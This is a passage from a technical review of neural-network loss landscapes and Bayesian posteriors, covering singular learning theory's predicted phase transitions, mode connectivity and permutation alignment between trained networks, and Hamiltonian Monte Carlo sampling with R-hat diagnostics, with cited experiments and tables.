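| 15,000 | 348.1 | 342.3 | 0.003 |

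The simple solution's share falls from 90 to 10 percent over a range of about 500 training examples. Two functions can therefore both be clearly present in the posterior at one training set size, while one is practically absent at a slightly different size.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the prediction on a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is nonzero at a time. The network assigns each input an arrow in the plane, and in its good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. All six inputs have an arrow in the hexagon solution, but in the pentagon solution one input has no effective arrow, and the network outputs zero for that input whatever its value.

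The two networks clearly have different prediction strategies, because changing the sixth input affects the output of only one of them. The pentagons also differ in which of the six inputs is missing, so there are six kinds of pentagon function with the same expected loss and the same $\lambda$.

The researchers derived the loss and $\lambda$ of each polygon exactly:

| Solution | Loss | $\lambda$ | Constant from the prior |
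|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the outputs, which leaves 17 directions that do and a $\lambda$ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the missing input's arrow (two parameters) and bias can also vary within limits without changing the outputs. That leaves 14 directions and a $\lambda$ of 7. The constant, half the sum of the squared parameters, comes from the Gaussian prior and penalises the hexagon's longer arrows.

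With all three terms, the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon is at 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, using six chains for each of ten datasets at every size, and classified the samples by number of corners. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. The classification was unreliable below about 400 examples, so the apparent agreement there is only weak evidence for the prediction.

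The match is good evidence for the theory, but it depends on the constant. The loss and $\lambda$ alone would predict a switch at about 445 examples.

### Later tests in larger networks

Research on transformers has compared similar trade-offs with the results of ordinary training, which uses gradient descent instead of posterior sampling. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from a short series of examples. The training data came from a fixed set of rules. A network can memorise the set and work out which rule applies, or use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any linear rule. Memorising gives a lower training loss but fails on rules outside the set.

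With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved to memorising, so their performance on new rules improved and then worsened. The estimated $\lambda$ of the memorising networks rose with the number of rules and overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where this two-stage pattern first appeared. This fits the idea that a simple solution gives way to a complex one, with training time in place of the amount of data.

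With 362 or more rules, however, the networks kept using ridge regression, although the formula implies that the more accurate solution should eventually replace it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or that training may differ from Bayesian inference in a more basic way.

Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. Every training sequence either satisfied both the correct rule and a simpler one, which only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, or violated both. The two rules therefore had equal training loss, so only $\lambda$ and lower-order terms could make their posterior probabilities differ. The ratio of those probabilities is roughly $n$ raised to the difference in $\lambda$, or about 10,000 to 1 with 10,000 examples and a difference of 1.

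They looked for training sequences that would raise the $\lambda$ of one solution more than the other's, added these sequences to the data, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. Accuracy on sequences where the two rules disagree is near one for networks that check nesting and near zero for networks that count.

| Training data | Mean accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
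| Original | 0.310 |
| With sequences chosen to favour counting | 0.004 |
| With sequences chosen to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and in the second row all 100 networks learned to count. But the sequences meant to favour nesting lowered $\lambda$ for both solutions, much more for nesting, whereas the researchers had expected them to raise the $\lambda$ of the counting solution. Adding sequences also changes the gradients directly, so the experiment does not show that $\lambda$ caused the shift in what networks learned. Even a modest difference in $\lambda$ should give one solution nearly all the posterior probability, yet training on the original data produced both kinds of network, so the fraction of networks that learned each solution probably differed from that solution's share of the posterior.

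A different theory predicts similar switches in wide networks. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) used one network, the target, to generate labels for another with the same architecture, and let the amount of data grow in proportion to the number of weights. With little data, the learning network learns roughly a quadratic approximation of the target. Beyond a critical amount, its hidden units begin to match individual units of the target. An earlier analysis, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), reports simulations in which the test error stayed constant up to this point and then dropped suddenly. For some targets, the samplers and optimisers that Barbier and colleagues tried stayed stuck at the less accurate solution even with enough data.

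### What the asymptotic formula leaves out

The two-term formula describes a fixed network as the number of examples grows without limit. At realistic sizes the omitted terms can matter. The fuller expansion for a region is

$$F=n\ell+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{terms that stay bounded},$$

where $m$, the multiplicity, is a whole number that describes the geometry of the best settings. The cross-shaped region for $a^2b^2$ has $m=2$, which accounts for the logarithm in its area. The bounded terms include the effect of the prior. In the worked example, a difference of 5 in these terms would move the switch by about 560 examples. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) likewise cautions that all four kinds of term can compete when one compares two solutions.

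Some switches between solutions depend entirely on the smaller terms that the two-term formula omits. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and much later finds a general rule with the same training loss and lower complexity. When the losses are equal, the formula always favours the simpler solution, so it cannot explain why the memorising one comes first. The omitted terms could explain this. If the general rule has a $\lambda$ that is lower by 2 but a constant term that is higher by 15, it gains more posterior weight than the memorising solution once $2\log n$ exceeds 15, at about 1,800 examples.

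Estimating $\lambda$ is also difficult. Researchers usually sample parameter values near those of a trained network and measure how much the loss rises on average, but the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates for some of the flattest solutions, although $\lambda$ cannot be negative.

The formula describes posterior probability, not the path of gradient descent. In the toy model, gradient descent also moved between polygons, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose each time the loss fell. But Chen and colleagues never saw it switch from pentagon to hexagon, the transition that dominates the posterior, possibly because high barriers separate the two. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to the stages of ordinary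 training is only conjectured. *Math for AI safety* still lists the connection to gradient descent as a central open question.

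## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

In early 2018, two research groups independently reported that networks trained from different random starts can be joined by curved paths along which the training loss stays low, even though the loss is usually high along the straight line between them. This is called mode connectivity. Modes that look separate may therefore belong to one connected region. However, a path that looks flat in mean loss can still pass through points of extremely low posterior density.

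### Barriers on a straight line

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the mean training loss per example. The straight line between two networks consists of the weight settings $(1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest rise above the loss interpolated between the ends, which Tran and colleagues write as

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[\ell\big((1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B\big)-(1-t)\,\ell(\theta_A)-t\,\ell(\theta_B)\Big].$$

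Some earlier papers subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead. The two definitions agree when the ends have equal loss. But if the loss rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.3, the barrier is zero under the formula above and 0.1 under the older one.

A loss barrier can separate two parameter settings that compute the same function. Take the linear network $f(x)=c\,a\,x$, with one hidden unit, and data that it fits only when $ac=1$. The settings $(a,c)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ compute the same function, but at their midpoint, $(0,0)$, the network outputs zero for every input. Every continuous path between the two settings crosses this barrier, because $a$ must pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and $ac$ is zero there.

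With a second hidden unit, the signs of $a_1$ and $c_1$ can both be reversed without changing the function at any point along the way. The function is then $(a_1c_1+a_2c_2)x$. First, $c_1$ falls to 0 while $a_2c_2$ rises from 0 to 1, keeping the sum at 1. While $c_1$ is 0, $a_1$ can move to −1 without affecting the output. Then $c_1$ moves to −1 while $a_2c_2$ returns to 0, again keeping the sum at 1.

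Extra units do not guarantee a low-loss path in every architecture. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) analyses linear networks with invertible square weight matrices, where the zero-loss solutions form separate pieces. Permuting the hidden units can move a solution from one piece to another, so all solutions become connected once permutations are allowed.

### Two ways to find a curve

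Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random starts, held them fixed, and then trained a curve between them. One of their curves is a quadratic Bezier curve with a single free point $\varphi$, which is itself a full set of weights:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\varphi+t^2\,\theta_B .$$

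Each training step picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1 and computes the gradient of the network's loss at $\theta(t)$ on a batch of training examples. Multiplying that gradient by $2t(1-t)$ gives the update for $\varphi$. Repeating the step lowers the average loss over the curve. The researchers also tried a path of two straight segments that meet at a trained bend.

They used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Each has 50,000 training images. VGG-16 is an image classifier with 16 layers, and ResNets are deeper classifiers with shortcut connections between layers. The table gives training losses, including the weight-decay penalty.

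| Network and data | Loss at the ends | Highest on the straight line | Highest on the Bezier curve | Highest on two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.569 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

Giving ten classes equal probability produces a loss of $\log 10$, or about 2.30, so the worst networks on the CIFAR-10 lines do no better than uniform guessing. The VGG-16 Bezier curve avoids this region and is only 1.55 times as long as the straight line. It is one of many possible routes. Two bent paths trained between the same pair of networks had bends 29.6 units apart in weight space, while the networks were 50 units apart.

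*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) adapted an algorithm that chemists use to find low-energy routes between molecular states. The algorithm, AutoNEB, first places a row of intermediate networks, called pivots, on the straight line between the two trained networks. At each step, it moves every pivot downhill along the loss gradient, after removing the part of the gradient that points along the path. Otherwise, the pivots would slide towards the ends and leave the highest stretch unmeasured. It also keeps the pivots evenly spaced. After each of 14 rounds, it checks nine points between neighbouring pivots and adds a pivot where the loss is well above the value interpolated from those neighbours.

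AutoNEB can get stuck on a high-loss path, so Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks per architecture and looked for indirect paths through other networks. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, they form a path from A to C whose peak loss is the higher of their two peaks. The researchers first connected one network to all the others, then repeatedly tried to replace the link with the highest peak loss.

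For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, training loss averaged 0.0162 at the ends of the remaining paths and 0.0324 at their highest points. For a 100-layer DenseNet, which has many more shortcut connections, the average rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the loss of ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298. Peaks were generally lower in deeper and wider networks. Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity is the reason. They show that adding a third hidden unit to a two-unit XOR network lets the original two units exchange roles without any errors.

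### Doubts about the early results, and newer methods

The 2018 methods do not reliably connect every pair of networks. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) found that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed by default, so two runs begin from identical weights. In two VGG-16 networks trained this way, the weights of corresponding layers had cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98. With different seeds, the similarities were close to zero, and the curve-finding method produced a path with a peak training loss above 1.15.

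This does not show that the published results came from networks with a shared start. Garipov and colleagues state that their networks had different random starts and that they ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the released script uses PyTorch. The failed curve is only one case, but it casts doubt on how easily the result carries over to other pairs.

Tian and colleagues also ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20, and the peak loss along the paths ranged from 0.52 to 1.65. Draxler and colleagues had warned that single runs can fail, so they replaced their worst paths. Their low average losses are for the best set of paths they could find between ten solutions, and are therefore weak evidence of how often a single run succeeds.

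Tian and colleagues' method moves one network towards another in thousands of small steps, beginning with a few layers and gradually adding more. After each step, it rescales each layer's weights to restore their original variance, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. It then trains the network briefly to bring the loss back below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, they tried at least ten pairs of networks for each of three architectures, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path. For ResNet-18, it peaked at about 0.04, or 0.006 after extra tuning. A ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre processor.

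A path made of separate low-loss points could still have barriers between them. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) found such barriers in a network with 136 weights, where the low-loss valleys curved so sharply that the loss was much higher between neighbouring points on a path. Tian and colleagues therefore measured the loss between consecutive points for several architectures and found no such barriers.

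The experiments suggest that all ordinary training solutions might lie in one connected low-loss region, but they cover a limited set of image classifiers, and no theory establishes this for modern architectures. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, August 2026) extended the method to two other kinds of model. One, trained on photographs of flowers, was a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The other was NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions.

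To suit each architecture, Yao and colleagues changed the order in which layers move. They also used a different optimiser for the retraining. On the diffusion model's path, the training loss peaked at 0.03, compared with 0.17 with AutoNEB. For NanoCLIP, it peaked at 0.09, compared with 6.69 with AutoNEB. These results show that low-loss paths also exist between networks that aren't classifiers, although the study connected only one pair of networks of each kind.

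### Straight paths after shared training

Some pairs of networks can be joined by a straight low-loss path. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to completion with different data orders and random image alterations. They then measured classification error along the straight line between the two trained networks. They called the pair linearly mode connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

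When the copies split before any training, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Starting from the same weights is therefore not enough to put two networks in one basin. The barrier disappeared if the copies shared the first 3 percent of training for ResNet-20, or the first 20 percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

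Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full training run after the split, and the barriers were the same. Early training thus largely determines which basin a network reaches. An ensemble whose members share that early phase may sample only one basin, even if each member then trains separately for a long time.

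### Aligning the units

Permutations of hidden units can explain some of the barriers between networks trained from different initial weights. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and a copy has the same units in swapped order. At the midpoint between the two networks, both hidden units have the same weights, the average of the original two. The midpoint network can therefore do no more than a network with one hidden unit, which cannot solve XOR, for example. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that barriers between ordinary training solutions would probably vanish once their hidden units were suitably reordered.

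*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three ways to find that order. The fastest, weight matching, reorders the units of network B to make its weights as close as possible to those of network A. Suppose A's two hidden units have incoming weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and B's have $(0.1,0.9)$ and $(0.9,0.1)$. The products of corresponding weights sum to 0.2 in the listed order and 1.8 after a swap, so the algorithm swaps B's units.

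In a deep network, reordering one layer changes how the next layer's weights line up, and finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard. The algorithm therefore solves one layer at a time, keeping the others fixed. For layer $k$, it chooses the permutation matrix

$$P_k=\arg\max_P\Big\langle P,\;W_k^{A}P_{k-1}(W_k^{B})^\top+(W_{k+1}^{A})^\top P_{k+1}W_{k+1}^{B}\Big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The first term compares the units' incoming weights, and the second compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm goes through the layers in random order until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The second method matches units by how they respond to training data. The third searches for the order of units that gives the midpoint a low loss, and it worked best but was far slower.

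All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on MNIST. Weight matching also removed it between ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, but only when their layers were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier shrank by only 67 percent. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports the same pattern in fully connected networks.

A remaining barrier could mean that the two networks really are different, or that the algorithm missed the right permutation. There are far too many permutations to check, so Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for realistic networks. They also constructed solutions by hand that no permutation can join with a low-loss straight line, so the architecture alone does not guarantee connectivity. These solutions do not refute the conjecture, which concerns only solutions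 that ordinary training finds.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that greater width itself may matter more for low straight-line barriers than the larger number of permutations that comes with it. Zhan, Li and Wu found in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* that the barrier after alignment does not fall steadily with width in two-layer ReLU networks. Depth also seems to affect straight and curved paths differently. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that straight-line connectivity between aligned ResNets worsens with depth, whereas Draxler and colleagues found lower loss peaks on curved paths in deeper networks.

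Matching two transformers takes more than permutations, because their attention layers have continuous symmetries. Tran and colleagues developed a matching algorithm that handles these symmetries and found that straight-line connectivity depends heavily on how the network encodes token positions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises the general finding that straight-line connectivity typically fails between raw weights but often appears after researchers account for a model's symmetries.

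### Aligning more than two networks

Low barriers between pairs do not prove that all the networks fit into one basin. Suppose reordering network B removes its barrier with A, and reordering C removes C's barrier with A. The reordered B and C may still have a barrier between them, and removing it might require a different order for C, which could bring back the barrier with A.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak connectivity, in which each pair of networks may use its own permutation, from strong connectivity, in which one permutation per network must work for every pair. Only the strong form would put all the solutions in one basin. The paper gives evidence for an intermediate form. A single permutation aligned two networks at corresponding points throughout their training, and in separate tests a single permutation also kept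 two networks aligned as the researchers progressively removed weights from both. The paper conjectures that sufficiently wide networks have strong connectivity, but tests on pairs cannot confirm this.

Tran and colleagues also cite Sonthalia and colleagues (2025), who identified star-shaped regions of solutions. In such a region, straight low-loss lines run from a central network to the others, but the straight line between two outer networks may cross a loss barrier. A low-loss path through the centre still connects any two networks, but the region is not a single basin, and averaging the weights of two outer networks could give a poor result.

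### How the function changes along a path

Networks along a path of low training loss can compute different functions. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of test images misclassified by any two of their ResNets or DenseNets overlapped by at most 70 percent. The networks at the two ends of a path therefore computed different functions, so the function had to change somewhere along it.

Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end of a ResNet-164 curve with those of a second network on the same curve. The pair's test error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From four tenths onwards, the pair did as well as an ensemble of the two ends. The networks between the ends also added useful variety. An ensemble of 50 networks from a two-segment path had a test error of 21.03 percent, compared with 22.0 percent for an ensemble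 of the two ends and 21.01 percent for an ensemble of three separately trained networks.

By contrast, the predicted answers barely change along a path reported in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026). The study applied the method of Tian and colleagues to separately trained networks that add two numbers modulo 97, and the loss on the full dataset stayed below 0.0015 along the path. If the dataset contains all $97\times97=9{,}409$ possible pairs, the total loss was below about 14. Each wrong answer adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, to that total, so no network on the path can have given more than 20 wrong answers. The networks could still differ in confidence or in how they compute the sum.

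Training loss is also a poor guide to performance on new data along a path. Garipov and colleagues measured networks along one of their two-segment paths between wide ResNets. All of these networks classified every training image correctly, but test error rose from about 4.5 percent at the ends of the path to 10.4 percent between them. Tian and colleagues saw test loss increase along their ResNet-18 paths while training loss stayed low.

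In the diffusion model of Yao and colleagues, test loss along the path reached 0.15 even though training loss never exceeded 0.03. They also generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks from the path, using the same starting noise. Networks in the middle of the path generally produced worse images than those at the ends, by a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images.

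A rise in test loss along a path is evidence that the function changes, but it is not a barrier between posterior modes, because the posterior depends on the training data and the prior, not the test data. Stable test error is weaker evidence that the function stays the same, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. None of these measurements tests for different prediction strategies, although some studies have tested for them along paths between networks that rely on different cues.

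### From training loss to posterior density

Papers on mode connectivity usually report the mean loss per example, but the posterior depends on the total. For $N$ training examples, the ratio of the posterior densities at two weight settings is

$$\frac{p(\theta'\mid D)}{p(\theta\mid D)}=e^{-N[\ell(\theta')-\ell(\theta)]}\;\frac{p(\theta')}{p(\theta)},$$

where $\ell$ excludes the weight-decay penalty. If a reported loss includes the penalty, the exponential already accounts for the prior. With 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.01 in mean loss is a rise of 500 in total loss. The likelihood then falls by a factor of $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, although the rise would hardly be visible on a typical plot.

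The next table applies this to the paths of Draxler and colleagues, whose reported losses exclude the penalty. The figures are approximate, partly because the images were randomly altered during training, so there was no fixed set of 50,000.

| Network and data | Rise in mean loss | Rise in total loss | Factor by which the likelihood falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0021 | 105 | $10^{46}$ |
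| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 810 | $10^{352}$ |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.255 | 12,750 | $10^{5537}$ |

For the modular addition path, the total rise is at most 14, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 million. A mean loss considered negligible in one study can therefore correspond to a large barrier in another, depending on the number of examples.

Whether two networks belong to the same region also depends on the highest loss allowed in it. The ResNet-20 solutions are connected if the region includes losses up to the peaks of the paths. At a lower threshold they might be separate, or a path that nobody has found might connect them. A known path puts an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier, but failing to find a better path doesn't show that the barrier can't be lower.

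Even when the loss along a path never rises above its value at the ends, the networks at the ends may not be peaks of the posterior. On the VGG-16 Bezier curve, the penalised training loss dropped from about 0.039 at an end to 0.028 at the curve's lowest point. With 50,000 examples, this makes the posterior density about $e^{550}$ times higher at the lowest point than at the end.

Comparing points with the best network can also exaggerate the difficulty of a crossing, because posterior samples rarely have the lowest possible loss. Combining the likelihood with the $\varepsilon^\lambda$ volume rule of singular learning theory gives the distribution of the total excess loss $E=N\varepsilon$ among posterior samples:

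$$p(E)\propto E^{\lambda-1}e^{-E}.$$

Across samples, the total loss above the minimum has mean $\lambda$ and standard deviation $\sqrt\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, a typical sample has a total loss about 1,000 above the minimum, with a standard deviation of about 32. A path that peaks 810 above the minimum would then have a lower loss than most samples, despite the factor of $10^{352}$. This assumes that the volume rule holds that far from the minimum, which researchers would need to check for the particular network.

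A low-loss corridor can obstruct a sampler by narrowing, even where the loss is flat. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 directions perpendicular to the path and narrows by 10 percent in each of them at some point. The cross-sectional volume there is multiplied by $0.9^{1000}$, or about $e^{-105}$. This reduces the probability as much as the rise in loss on the DenseNet path would if the width stayed constant. A sampler would rarely enter the narrow stretch, but a plot of the loss along the path would not reveal it.

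There is some evidence that corridors are narrow or sharply curved. Near one end of the diffusion model's path, Yao and colleagues replaced the remaining part with a straight line. The networks at the two ends of this line had very similar weights, yet the loss peaked at 0.038 on the line, compared with 0.034 on the original path. The difference is small and comes from one location. Measuring a corridor's width would require sampling the loss around many points on the path, not just along it.

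A sampler also has to find the path. The algorithms of Garipov, Draxler and Tian all build a path between two networks whose positions are already known, whereas an ordinary Markov chain has no information about where other solutions are. Garipov and colleagues suggested that future samplers could use known curves to move between modes. Such a sampler would still need separately trained networks as the endpoints of those curves.

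## What samplers and ensembles find, and the effect of width

A Markov chain can show whether networks with different predictions lie in one connected part of the posterior, but only if it moves far from its starting point. In a 2021 experiment that used an unusually large amount of computation, one very long chain produced nearly as wide a range of predictions as three chains together. Later studies ran thousands of shorter chains and found that in wide networks the distribution of a single weight loses its separate peaks and comes to resemble the prior. These results suggest that isolated modes are less of an obstacle than they once seemed, but they do not establish that the posterior is connected.

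### How a chain moves through weight space

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the total loss $L(\theta)$ as the height of a landscape and the current weights as the position of a particle. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum $r$, with one Gaussian component per weight, and simulates its frictionless motion. A perfect simulation would conserve the total energy

$$H(\theta,r)=L(\theta)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

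The simulation advances in small "leapfrog" steps, and each step requires the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. At the end, the chain accepts the new position with probability $\min(1,e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}})$ and otherwise stays where it was. This rule corrects for the simulation error, so the distribution of the samples converges to the exact posterior in the long run.

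If the barriers between modes are high, a sampler may not reach its long-run behavior in a feasible time. Suppose two modes differ in one direction, and the loss in that direction does not depend on the other weights. A particle at the bottom can cross a barrier of height $h$ only if $r_1^2/2$ exceeds $h$, where $r_1$ is its momentum in that direction. For $h=8$, this takes a Gaussian draw more than four standard deviations from zero, which happens about once in 16,000 iterations. For $h=50$, it takes ten standard deviations, and the probability is below $10^{-22}$. With 50,000 training examples, a rise of 50 in the total loss raises the mean loss by only 0.001. The particle's total kinetic energy is much larger, about half the number of weights, but it is spread over all directions.

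A chain can stay near its start even when there are no barriers. If it takes short steps in unrelated directions, it needs about four times as many steps to get twice as far. Long trajectories help because the particle keeps moving in a similar direction for a while, but they require many more gradient evaluations.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

To check whether chains have explored the same distribution, researchers start several from different points and compare them. The usual measure is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It applies to one quantity at a time, such as a single weight or the probability that the network gives to "horse" for a particular image. Let $W$ be the average variance of that quantity within a chain, and $V$ the variance of the chains' means. For long chains,

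$$\hat R\approx\frac{W+V}{W}.$$

Many programs report the square root of this ratio. If all the chains cover the same distribution, their means are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. A ratio of 1.1 means $V$ is a tenth of $W$. If each chain stays in its own region, $V$ can be much larger than $W$.

Functionally equivalent copies can make R-hat very large for the weights and leave it at 1 for the predictions. Suppose a network has two hidden units whose incoming weights average 1 and 3 in one chain, each with a variance of 0.01 within the chain. If a second chain samples the copy with the units swapped, the first unit's weight averages 1 in one chain and 3 in the other. These two means have a variance of 2, so R-hat for that weight is $2.01/0.01=201$. But the two chains sample the same functions, so their predictions have the same distribution.

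R-hat can be near 1 for every prediction even if all the chains miss the same mode, because they will still agree with one another. R-hat is also computed for each prediction separately, so it doesn't measure how predictions vary together. Suppose every network in one chain classifies two difficult images either both correctly or both wrongly, while every network in another chain gets exactly one right. If each image is classified correctly half the time in both chains, R-hat is 1 for both images, although the chains have no function in common. R-hat can therefore fail to detect differences in strategy, because a strategy is a pattern across many inputs.

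### One long chain and three chains compared

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and on a text classifier trained on IMDB film reviews. They wanted samples as close to the true posterior as possible, however much computation that took. To give the likelihood a clear meaning, they replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others, and left out random image alterations. They also replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function, which raised HMC's acceptance rate.

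They set the length of each trajectory to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior's standard deviation. Under the prior alone, each weight would oscillate like a mass on a spring with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its random initial momentum, not on where it started. On CIFAR-10, the prior variance was 1/5 and the step size was 0.00001, which gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took 512 of Google's TPU processors and as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the training data.

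The chains agreed much more in their predictions than in their weights. About 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most individual weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were in different parts of weight space. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

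A single chain also produced networks that strongly disagreed. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the probability they gave the correct label went back and forth between near 1 and near 0. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior has connected regions containing very different functions, since a chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes. This goes further than the existence of low-loss curves between trained networks, because the chain reached these different functions without being given any endpoints.

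They also plotted the posterior density on the plane through three samples from one chain, taken 50 iterations apart. The samples appeared to lie on three separate peaks, although the chain had moved between them. Such a plot can't show a path that leaves the plane, so separate peaks in a two-dimensional slice are poor evidence of separate modes.

The evidence for connected regions is good, but it comes from only three chains per task. The other 9 percent of CIFAR-10 probabilities did not meet the threshold, and R-hat could not detect a region that all three chains missed. The high R-hat values for some weights are expected if the chains were in different copies of the same region, but also if the regions contained different functions that happened to have similar means and variances on the test images.

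HMC predictions were more accurate than those of a deep ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary CIFAR test images, but less accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. Under heavy corruption, even one ordinarily trained network did better than the average of the HMC samples. Posterior samples and ordinarily trained networks therefore respond differently to at least some changes in the input, so an experiment on one group may not show how the other behaves.

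### Disagreement between ensemble members

The simplest measure of functional difference between two classifiers is the fraction of test examples on which they predict different labels:

$$\Delta(f,g)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_n)\neq g(x_n)\big].$$

How often two networks can disagree depends on their accuracy. If both are wrong on 10 percent of the examples, they can disagree on at most 20 percent. If there are ten classes, and the networks make mistakes independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other nine labels, they would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2/9$, or about 81 percent, of the examples and disagree on about 19 percent. Two less accurate networks would disagree more often even if their decision strategies were no more different, so comparisons of disagreement should account for the error rate.

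In 2019, Stanislav Fort and colleagues used this measure to compare networks saved during a single training run with networks trained from different random starts. Networks from one run made similar predictions even when their weights had moved far apart, while networks from separate starts disagreed much more. They concluded that separate starts reach different modes in function space, and that approximations built around one training run stay within a single mode. This helped explain why deep ensembles predict so well.

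By contrast, a single HMC chain gives more varied predictions, probably because it travels farther. One HMC sample on CIFAR-10 took over 70,000 gradient steps on the full dataset, whereas the later part of a training run moves only slightly around one solution. If so, the clusters that Fort and colleagues found reflect how local their search was, and do not prove that high barriers separate the clusters.

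Averaging can change accuracy only if the members disagree, so the gain from an ensemble is indirect evidence that its members compute different functions. Kobialka and colleagues trained small ResNets with 76,106 weights on CIFAR-10. A Laplace approximation around one solution reached 78.5 percent accuracy, and an ensemble of ten networks reached 82.2 percent. Running a sampler from each of the ten raised this to 82.7 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came with the separately trained networks, although a Laplace approximation is not the same as a single network and can predict worse than one.

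### Chains that start from trained networks

Recent samplers work in two stages. Ordinary training first finds several solutions from different random starts, as in a deep ensemble. A separate Markov chain then starts from each solution and explores the region around it. Sommer and colleagues studied this approach in 2024, and researchers call the result a Bayesian deep ensemble. In 2025 Sommer and colleagues introduced Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles, which use a sampler that tunes its own settings. Kobialka and colleagues ran each chain for 50,000 tuning steps and then for 10,000 more, of which they kept every tenth.

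Sommer and Rügamer collected results from several studies to show that such methods work beyond small networks. The log pointwise predictive density (LPPD) in the table is the average log probability that the combined prediction assigns to the correct answer, so higher is better. Stochastic weight averaging replaces a network's weights with their average over the last part of training.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
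|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | LPPD | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
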